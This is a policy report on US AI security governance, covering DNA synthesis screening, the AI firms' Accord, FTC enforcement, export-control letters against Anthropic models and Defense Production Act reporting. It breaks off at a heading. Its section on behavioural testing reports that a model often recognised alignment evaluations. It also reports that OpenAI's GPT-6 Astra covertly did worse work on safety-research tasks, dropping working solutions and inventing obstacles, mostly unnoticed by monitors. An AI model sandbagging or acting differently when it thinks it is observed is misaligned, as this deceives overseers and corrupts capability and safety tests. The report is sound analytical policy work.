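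A few weeks' head start can be enough to patch software, but Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) point out in *The Next Mythos Moments* that vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems for spotting outbreaks take far longer. If officials discover a month before release that a model helps people make pathogens, they have no time to build any of these. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that the government should prepare such defences, including the screening of synthetic DNA orders, before a dangerous model appears.

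### Screening synthetic DNA orders

An AI model can supply only information. Someone who wants to build a virus also needs genetic material, which laboratories commonly order from companies that make custom DNA. These companies can therefore stop a dangerous order no matter which model, if any, helped design it.

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack explains how his company and others screen DNA orders. They compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Screening costs money and delays orders, and a competitor that skips it may win the sale, so Gammack wants binding rules. He also warns that AI may help people redesign a sequence so that it keeps a harmful function without resembling anything in the databases.

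The federal government first published voluntary guidance on nucleic acid synthesis screening in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Under Biden's EO 14110, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) made screening a condition of research funding through a framework dated 29 April 2024 (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). Suppliers attested to their own compliance.

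On 5 May 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research, which told OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, by 3 August 2025. In a letter published by his office in June 2026, Senator Ossoff noted that more than 400 days had passed since the order and asked whether a new framework existed (Senator Ossoff's office, 2026). Suppliers were expecting the technical standard to change on 13 October 2026, from catching sequences that resemble listed threats to catching those with dangerous functions. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had not appeared.

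OSTP issued its replacement on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), citing *Science* magazine, reports that researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from government-approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen orders. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, so the last should apply from about October 2027.

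The same May 2025 order called for a new policy on dangerous research within 120 days, but that policy was late too. It is dated 20 July 2026 and bars federal money for work that risks making pathogens more harmful in specified ways, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*.

Biosecurity specialists welcomed the DNA policy but raised several concerns. Kevin Esvelt of MIT objected that it covers only sequences of 50 bases or more, so someone could order shorter fragments from several suppliers, and that it does not apply to anyone without federal funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worried about the benchtop machines that laboratories already own, since the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy them back. NIST is responsible for verifying suppliers, and Drew Endy of Stanford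 doubted that it would get the money to do so.

Trump could narrow the gap for privately funded customers by amending the policy so that a supplier wins approval only if it screens every order, whoever places it. Esvelt hopes that suppliers will screen every order even without this change. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) also recommends using federal purchasing requirements to promote screening, which would affect foreign suppliers too because they want to sell in the United States. Even under an amended policy, a supplier with no federally funded customers could ignore the requirements.

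Regulating that supplier requires a statute. Two existing laws, 42 USC 262a and 7 USC 8401, let the health and agriculture departments regulate who may hold and transfer listed pathogens and toxins. The health department's rules under the first law already cover some synthetic DNA that can produce a listed virus, but these laws probably do not let either department require screening of all orders. ARI's *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) asked Congress for clearer authority. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would have the Secretary of Commerce require all suppliers to screen orders, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* also looks to Congress to extend screening beyond federal grantees.

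### Why behaviour is harder to test than ability

A test of ability can give a clear positive result. If a model writes a working attack on a piece of software, it has that ability, and it doesn't matter much how the testers got it to try. But to learn whether a model will stay within its instructions, testers have to predict how it will behave with users and in situations that they haven't tested.

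Tests can miss rare failures. If a model oversteps its instructions once in 10,000 tasks, testers who run 1,000 tasks have about a 90% chance of seeing no such failure. A company that runs a million tasks daily with that model would see about a hundred failures a day. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that results are very hard to extend beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that the uncertainty grows when testers move from one model to several acting together.

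A model may also recognise that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute ran alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as people intend, on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in such an evaluation, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model can consider this and still act as it otherwise would, so the figure does not measure cheating. But good conduct in those cases is weaker evidence of how the model behaves when it believes nobody is checking. In a statement quoted by NPR, the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in contexts where models believe they are unobserved.

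*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) describes how OpenAI staff noticed GPT-6 Astra dropping solutions that worked and inventing obstacles. The researchers then gave the model matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the other. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap.

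The drop accompanied ethical doubts on the model's part. Some of the tasks seemed unsavoury, such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. The concern for testers is that Astra did worse work without saying so and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap widened during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

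This finding also matters for tests of ability. If a model can quietly do poor work on tasks it has doubts about, it might do the same when a government tester asks for help with a pathogen, and the tester would record a low score. OpenAI's experiment did not include such tests, but the possibility is a good reason to test a model's behaviour before trusting its low scores on biology.

Behavioural tests are still useful. Evaluations have produced what Mallen now considers strong evidence that current models, when they game a task, are not pursuing some long-term goal beyond it.

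### The Accord and its December milestones

No agency has a public order to run behavioural tests on commercial models. The nearest thing is the Accord, whose single page lists four layers of controls, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out. A company should:

- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways;
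- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the whole arrangement.

The Accord covers both subjects that section 3 of EO 14409 leaves out, but Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the ceremony but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft has, however, promised to let CAISI test its models. Meta has joined the Accord but was not among the five laboratories with CAISI agreements in May.

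The signatories' promises of 3 December vary in strength, to judge by the verbs in the White House statement that CNA reported:

| Date | Promise | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor alignment and keep models from unexpected access to systems | "agreed" |
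| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls in place | "committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | "will aim to" |

A company could meet every deadline and still have weak tests. The companies write the minimum standards themselves, and hiring an auditor by December 31 does not determine what the auditor may see or how long the work may take.

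### Whether the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the promises

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Legal force would have to come from elsewhere, most obviously section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, which The National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle* summarises, a practice is deceptive if it involves a material representation or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. The commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

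The FTC has used this power before to enforce voluntary promises. For years it brought cases against companies that claimed to follow the privacy principles agreed between the United States and the European Union but had let their certification lapse. Joining was voluntary, but the companies broke the law by telling customers something untrue.

The Accord is harder to enforce. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment points to the phrase "we believe each company should implement". A belief about what companies should do is hard to prove false. But an FTC lawyer would start with the signatories' declaration that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

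The December promises are easier to check, because a company either has an external auditor on 31 December or it doesn't. But the White House issued the statement, so the FTC would want to show that the company itself made or adopted the claim when addressing its customers. A sentence on the company's website or in its sales material would be enough.

The FTC can use Section 5 of the FTC Act to act against a company that gives a false account of its testing, but not to set a standard for the testing. If a company tells customers that an independent auditor checks its models when it has hired none, the FTC would have a strong case, at least if the claim mattered to buyers. If the company has hired an auditor, given it four days, received a favourable letter and described the arrangement accurately, it has deceived nobody, however poor the audit was.

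The penalty for a first violation of section 5 would also be modest. The commission generally obtains an order to stop, and it can seek civil fines only if the company then breaks the order.

The FTC is already investigating two of the signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. It confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating them and others over risks to consumers, but had not said whether it had found a violation, according to Keith (2026) in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. Two weeks later, it sent both companies subpoenas, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported. The subpoenas seek marketing materials as well as documents on incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. An agency building a deception case would want both kinds of documents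 so that it could compare the companies' claims with their conduct.

According to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, the Federal Trade Commission has cut back cases about what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about them. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, took a narrow view of the separate ban on unfair practices in a 2024 dissent, recalled in Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. He argued that unfairness requires substantial injury that consumers cannot avoid, and that a developer should not be held responsible for what others might do with a general-purpose tool.

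The FTC has recently been bolder on deception. In a policy statement it proposed on 1 July 2026, it treated consumers as entitled to expect that an AI system will faithfully pursue their stated objectives, and called it deceptive to steer the system away from those objectives without disclosure. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, calls this a "fairly aggressive theory". The commission aimed the statement at companies that alter outputs to satisfy state laws, but the same reasoning could apply to a company that knew its model covertly did poor work and hid this from paying customers. Such a case would be difficult to bring against OpenAI because it published its finding about Astra.

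A drawback of this kind of enforcement is that it applies only to broken promises, so a firm that signed nothing and says little about safety faces less risk than one that publishes detailed commitments. If the FTC pursued every shortfall, company lawyers would advise making vaguer commitments.

### The argument over self-regulation

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the Accord a significant positive step because every major American laboratory had accepted several layers of audit and review. Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Companies can change their own controls in days, while an agency rule takes far longer. If nobody yet knows how to test behaviour reliably, a federal rule might also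 lock in a poor method and give passing models official approval they don't deserve. Leicht and Phillips-Robins, who want more government capacity, also fear that a licensing scheme with obscure standards would damage American companies without making anyone much safer.

Supporters can point to how companies have behaved. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns in the same week as the signing, although no law required it to. The voluntary commitments that Biden obtained in 2023 also had some effect. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that *MIT Technology Review* found progress on companies' testing and cybersecurity a year later.

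Critics can cite the same history. When FedScoop asked 16 signatories after the 2024 election whether they would keep those commitments, only some said they would. The Accord is worded more loosely than its predecessor. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that it lets companies define safety for themselves and provides no consequences for a breach, and the AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky pointed out that it leaves "alignment" undefined (both reported in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*). Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, similarly objects that companies set the scope of their own oversight.

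Auditor independence is the weakest part of the Accord. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies can almost dictate terms to their evaluators. Anthropic's embedded evaluators come from Accenture, a consulting firm that also has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's products. METR, a leading nonprofit evaluator, takes no payment from the laboratories but has disclosed that its need for access to their models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Uncertain science is a reason to leave methods open and revise them often, but not a reason to let the company under test choose the tester and the timetable. SecureBio's four days with Astra illustrate the risk of giving the company that control.

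### A directive for both kinds of test

The quickest remedy would be for the Secretary of Commerce to direct CAISI to use its existing agreements to test for biological risk and for models that act against instructions, and to publish how many evaluations of each kind it has run. This would not require an executive order. An instruction from the president, however, would be harder for a later secretary to drop quietly, and it could bring in other departments.

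Trump could amend section 3(a) of EO 14409 to add biological and chemical abilities to the benchmark, with a separate threshold, so that a model could qualify on either ground. The NSA is the wrong agency to judge virology, so the amendment should give that decision jointly to CAISI, the Energy Department's national laboratories and the health department. Hersman proposes a standing centre where cleared staff from government and industry would share intelligence on weapons threats and run classified evaluations, beginning with biology. She would create it through the partnerships Trump ordered in NSPM-11. The centre would need secure computing and clearances for company staff. It might also need relief from export-control laws, which can make it an offence to pass on findings that would help someone build a weapon.

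It would be too early to set a pass mark for behaviour. The order could instead direct CAISI to examine records of how a model acted in ordinary use inside its developer's offices, where there is less to suggest a test, and to repeat OpenAI's method of giving a model the same task under different descriptions. It could also ask the Accord's auditors to send CAISI their full reports in confidence. Developers could consent to all of this in the same kind of cooperative research agreement that would suit the hacking tests.

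Trump could also ask the FTC for a second statement on AI and deception. In Executive Order 14365, he directed the commission to issue the first, which it proposed in July. The second could list the safety claims that the commission regards as material, such as an auditor's independence or the number of days the auditor had with a model. It would create no new duty, but it would warn the six signatories before they begin advertising their audits.

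The testers would also need a guaranteed minimum amount of time. Section 3(b) allows up to 30 calendar days, or about 21 working days. AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs 20 working days, so biological and behavioural tests would have to run alongside the NSA's work from the first day.

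## Using export controls to hold back a model

EO 14409 gives officials no power to stop a release, even if they dislike the test results. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different law to tell Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use two models that were already on the market. Anthropic switched them off for everyone.

### How export controls work

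An export control forbids people to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad without government permission. The main statute for products with both civilian and military uses is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Unlike earlier export control statutes, it has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*.

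The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules under the Act, known as the Export Administration Regulations. These rules set out which items need a licence, and for which countries and users. Companies apply to BIS for a licence, and officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments also review the applications. Exporting without a required licence is unlawful, and a wilful violation is a crime.

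The Act also treats some transfers inside the United States as exports. If an engineer in California gives controlled source code to a foreign colleague in the same office, the company has made a "deemed export." Under the definitions in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter, permanent residents (green card holders) do not count as foreign.

BIS usually creates a licence requirement by publishing a rule. It can also send an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter takes effect immediately, and BIS does not have to publish it. According to a law-firm article on Mondaq (2026), BIS sent such letters to Nvidia in 2025 about chips bound for China. A letter suits a danger that officials have only just noticed, because BIS can send one in an afternoon.

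### The letters of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that blocked requests for help with hacking, among other things. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few selected organisations could use it, for defending their systems.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It required an "individually-validated license", which officials approve case by case, before any foreign national could access either model. It also threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to the Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Spencer Fane's commentary *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to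 comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models worldwide.

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). The exemption covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but the letter left the licence requirement for Fable 5 in place, according to Mayer Brown on Mondaq (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore became available again first, presumably because officials knew who would be using it.

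Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. His third letter, quoted by The Indian Express (2026), recorded what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks in the models and address them;
- work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, including for future models;
- tell the government about malicious activity.

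In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research.

### Two accounts of the danger

Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached the government. Lutnick's first letter, which Reuters saw, cited as the legal reason for acting a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models (Reuters, in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness" in addressing the weaknesses. David Sacks said he hoped Anthropic would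 fix the problem so that Fable 5 could return.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. When asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He named CAISI as the office that makes such assessments, S&P Global (2026) reported.

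Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the first letter, said that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same software flaws. Even so, it trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

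If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, the case for an emergency looks weak. But Anthropic's comparison with weaker models only shows that this technique gave users little extra help. It doesn't rule out that a foreign intelligence service with time and money would have found a broader way around the safeguards, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one.

### Whether a model is an "item"

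Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, did sue. Legion argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers under the statute. The government can argue that the case became moot when it lifted the controls. Section 4821 of the Act is another obstacle for Legion because it exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge agencies in court.

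The department's legal argument has several steps, all of which must hold. The department must first show that an AI model is an "item", which the Act defines as a commodity, software or technology. Technology includes information "necessary for the development, production, or use" of an item.

Mayer Brown finds two problems: the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and the letter did not identify any other product that the two models were necessary to develop, produce or use. Calling a model software is probably the easiest step for the department to defend, and it would avoid the second problem because software counts as an item whether or not anything else depends on it.

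### Whether giving access is an "export"

The department's next step is much weaker, because Anthropic has not obviously shipped or released the model to anyone. When a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, they receive an answer, but the weights and code stay on a server.

BIS itself used to take this view. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, it said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. BIS also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend its powers to remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Congress has not passed the bill, and BIS's support for it suggests that the agency's existing powers do not cover remote access.

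The government could reply that the model's answers are exports. If a model writes working attack code for a foreign user, it sends something dangerous across the border even if the model itself stays in the country. Mayer Brown mentions a narrower reading of the letter along these lines. That reading might justify requiring a licence for that kind of output, but not for summarising a contract for a foreign user.

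The argument is stronger when applied to Anthropic's foreign engineers, because giving them source code or weights closely fits the definition of a deemed export. Yet the department let the company's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, while foreign customers still had no access to Fable 5.

### Whether the two cited powers apply

Lutnick cited two powers in the letter of 12 June. Section 4817(b)(1) of the U.S. Code lets the secretary control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It expressly allows interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required", which is what an is-informed letter does.

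However, the section applies only to technology that the government has identified through a process involving several agencies and a period for public comment. In a letter on 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed that process (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later said that no interagency review had taken place and that an is-informed letter did not require one. That may be true of such letters in general, but it does not explain how the two models became identified technology. The department's best answer may be that in 2018 it sought public comment on a list of candidate technologies that included AI. But seeking comment on AI as a broad category is far from identifying a particular kind of model.

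The other power is 15 CFR 744.22(b), which stems from controls that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced in 2021. It allows BIS to require a licence, by individual notice, when there is "an unacceptable risk" that an item will reach certain military intelligence services. The regulation, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few embargoed countries such as Iran.

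Mayer Brown accepts that the risk had some factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but knows of no precedent for using this regulation against every foreigner. The government could argue that a Russian intelligence officer can open an account from any country under a false name, so a licence requirement for Russia alone would miss him. That is a fair point, but it applies to almost any online service, and if a court accepted it, the regulation's list of countries would mean very little. Under the regulation, officials also start from a presumption of denial, so a Canadian law firm applying for a licence would have to overcome a presumption that BIS wrote with Russian military intelligence in mind.

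Challengers could also cite the Act's statement of policy. In it, Congress said that controls by one country on items "widely available from foreign sources" are generally less effective, and that officials may use the Act only to further all of its listed objectives. If a Chinese model could find the same flaws, withholding Fable 5 denied foreign attackers little. The department would answer that it was worried about the model's full abilities, not those particular flaws, and judges are usually reluctant to second-guess officials on such questions.

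### The November rule on rented chips

Five months later, BIS dealt with a related problem by issuing a rule. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. BIS released the rule on 16 November 2026, to take effect when published on 19 November as scheduled, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

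The rule sets its threshold in "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) passes on an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

| | Letter of 12 June | Rule of November |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anthropic | Chip exporters and anyone holding the chips, including foreign data centres |
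| What needs a licence | Any access by a foreign person to two named models | Chips for data centres that give companies from listed countries more than 12 million units of computing power |
| Countries | All | Macau and 22 others, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Exceptions | None at first | Systems that only recommend products or content |
| Time to comply | About 90 minutes | 90 days for data centres that already serve such companies |
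| Public comment | None | 60 days, starting when the rule took effect |

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling, unless the recipient is American-owned and the supplier reports the shipments.

A company can read the rule and work out whether it is covered, which only Anthropic could do with the June letter. But the rule has faults. BIS took comments only after putting it into force. BIS also maintains that renting such chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, a position that the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks as a surprise to the companies involved. And the rule gives BIS a new power to send more private letters.

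WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule, again because the rule regulates remote access. But BIS has a better argument here than it had against Anthropic. The chips in a Malaysian data centre are physical goods that left the United States under export controls, whereas Fable 5 stayed on its servers when a Canadian used it. The Act also expressly covers a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country.

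In the same rule, BIS formally rescinded Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it had never enforced. The older rule required a licence to export the weights of the largest closed models. There is now no published export rule on when an AI model needs a licence.

### Governing by letter

Within three weeks of the letter, the government had obtained a stronger filter on Fable 5, a named group of users for Mythos 5 and promises about future models. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary testing framework in EO 14409. When a member suggested that BIS write more rules, Kessler answered that more regulation does not necessarily mean more security.

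Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration increasingly makes major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to set out a transparent process for doing so. The company received the letter even though it had cooperated with the government before releasing the models. A developer might reasonably conclude from this case that volunteering for tests offers little protection.

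The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns of political misuse and of customers turning to Chinese AI, as critics of the testing framework do. It also notes that the letter followed a public clash with Anthropic over military use of its models. It cites an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only six to nine months, and argues for spending the money on repairing vulnerable software instead. Six months is still useful to a hospital that needs to install patches, so a short restriction can be justified if defenders use the time.

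### What export controls cannot reach

American citizens and permanent residents using a model inside the United States are not receiving an export. They lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from other users. The company has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, according to the article on Mondaq. A developer that can check nationality quickly could obey the next letter and keep selling in the United States, where criminals could still misuse the model. Such letters therefore become less effective at stopping all use of a model as companies get better at identifying their users.

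Export law is also poorly suited to regulating reliability. Its stated aims concern foreign armies, weapons, terrorism and deliberate attacks on infrastructure. If a model deletes an American company's records by mistake, there is no foreign recipient and usually no one acting with hostile intent. The department can attach conditions to a licence, possibly including reliability tests, but it would have to connect those tests to a danger abroad. A developer with no foreign users or staff would not need the licence.

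The department also cannot recall weights that a developer has already published for anyone to download. The regulations generally exclude published software and technology, and copies would be abroad within minutes anyway.

### What a published rule would have to define

Trump could direct the Secretary of Commerce to replace letters with a rule on foreign access to models. Mayer Brown suggests using category 0Y521, where BIS can place newly controlled items that it has not yet added to its permanent list. BIS could do this fairly quickly, and the same threshold would apply to every developer.

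The rule would have to define which models are dangerous enough to control. Biden's rule covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains. Computing used in training is easy to measure but only a rough guide to what a model can do. A test of hacking ability would be more accurate, but the NSA's threshold under EO 14409 is secret. BIS could publish a general description of the abilities it is worried about and tell each developer privately whether its model has them.

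It would also have to define access. Downloading a model's weights, adjusting the model with one's own data and asking it questions give a user very different degrees of control. A rule limited to weights and source code would have the strongest legal basis. A rule that covered ordinary questions could do more against distillation, in which foreign developers train their own models on an American model's answers. But it would be open to the same objection as the June letter until Congress passed something like the Remote Access Security Act.

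BIS would then need to decide which countries to restrict and what checks developers must make. Biden's rule presumed approval for 18 allies and partners, including Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. Officials cannot license hundreds of millions of users one at a time, so the rule would need a general exemption for developers that verify their customers to a stated standard.

A bypass of a model's safeguards is a different problem because it can suddenly make an acceptable model dangerous. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which Fortune (2026) describes as a common scoring system with a shared playbook for responding. The draft scores a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. BIS could use the scale, but CAISI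 should score the bypasses, since the companies would otherwise be grading their own products.

Some emergencies would still call for a letter. Trump could require the secretary to obtain a written finding from CAISI before sending one, give the developer a day or two to respond if the danger allows, and state what would end the restriction. The four House members asked the department for most of this information in June. These steps would need no new statute, but CAISI would need staff who can test a reported bypass within hours, and BIS would need staff to process the resulting licence applications. This year's BIS budget request would raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million.

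## Requiring developers to report incidents and test results

Officials learned of the way around Fable 5's safeguards from a report by Amazon's researchers that no law required anyone to send. No federal rule now requires AI developers to report what their models can do or have done.

A reporting duty could apply at different points in a model's life, and the legal position differs at each:

| Report | What officials would learn | Federal duty on 6 December 2026 | Nearest existing power |
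|---|---|---|---|
| Test results before release | What a model can do, while defenders still have time to prepare | None; developers may volunteer under EO 14409 | Defense Production Act |
| Models used only inside the company | Which unreleased systems exist and how the company guards them | None | Defense Production Act |
| Incidents after the fact | What went wrong and who else is exposed | None specific to AI | The 2022 cyber incident reporting law, once its rule takes effect |

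### The information power in the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that the president could put military orders ahead of civilian ones and pay companies to expand supply. Section 705 of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4555) also lets the president require any person, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", to answer questions, keep records, file reports and admit inspectors, as far as is necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. This power expressly covers gathering information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

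The Commerce Department has mostly used section 705 for surveys. It sends the companies in an industry a questionnaire about their output, suppliers and finances, then writes a study of the industry's weak points.

In section 4.2 of EO 14110, Biden used the same power to have Commerce collect reports "on an ongoing basis" from companies developing what he called dual-use foundation models. The definition in the Federal Register covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that performed well at seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

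Since nobody can measure those abilities before training, Biden also set interim thresholds based on computing:

- 10^26 operations to train a model;
- 10^23 operations if the training data were mainly biological sequences;
- a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for a cluster of machines in one data centre, joined by very fast networking.

A cluster at that threshold would need at least 11.5 days to train a model using 10^26 operations. Companies developing models above the model thresholds had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Owners of large clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

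Commerce began with a pilot survey in early 2024. On 11 September 2024, it proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on any qualifying activity planned for the next six months, then answer the department's questions within 30 days. It estimated that no more than 15 companies were above the thresholds. Trump revoked EO 14110 in January 2025, and Commerce never issued a final rule. The revocation did not affect section 705, so Trump could give Commerce the same instruction.

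### Whether the Act is in force

Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary. The temporary provisions lapsed on 30 September 2025 (Haynes Boone, *Defense Production Act Lapse*, 2025), and Congress revived them that November. Section 705 is not among the four permanent sections listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

A later extension ran to 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the text of a stopgap funding bill, moved the date to 11 December 2026. Trump signed the bill, including an extension for defence production, in early September, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). The temporary provisions are therefore in force on 6 December but will expire five days later unless Congress acts again.

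A House bill would extend them for five years and add conditions to some of the president's other powers under the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

If Congress lets the Act lapse, section 705 may not end immediately, because it entitles the president to information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". Those two years seem meant for finishing work begun under the Act, so a company could reasonably argue that they do not support a new reporting scheme.

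### The argument over standing AI reports

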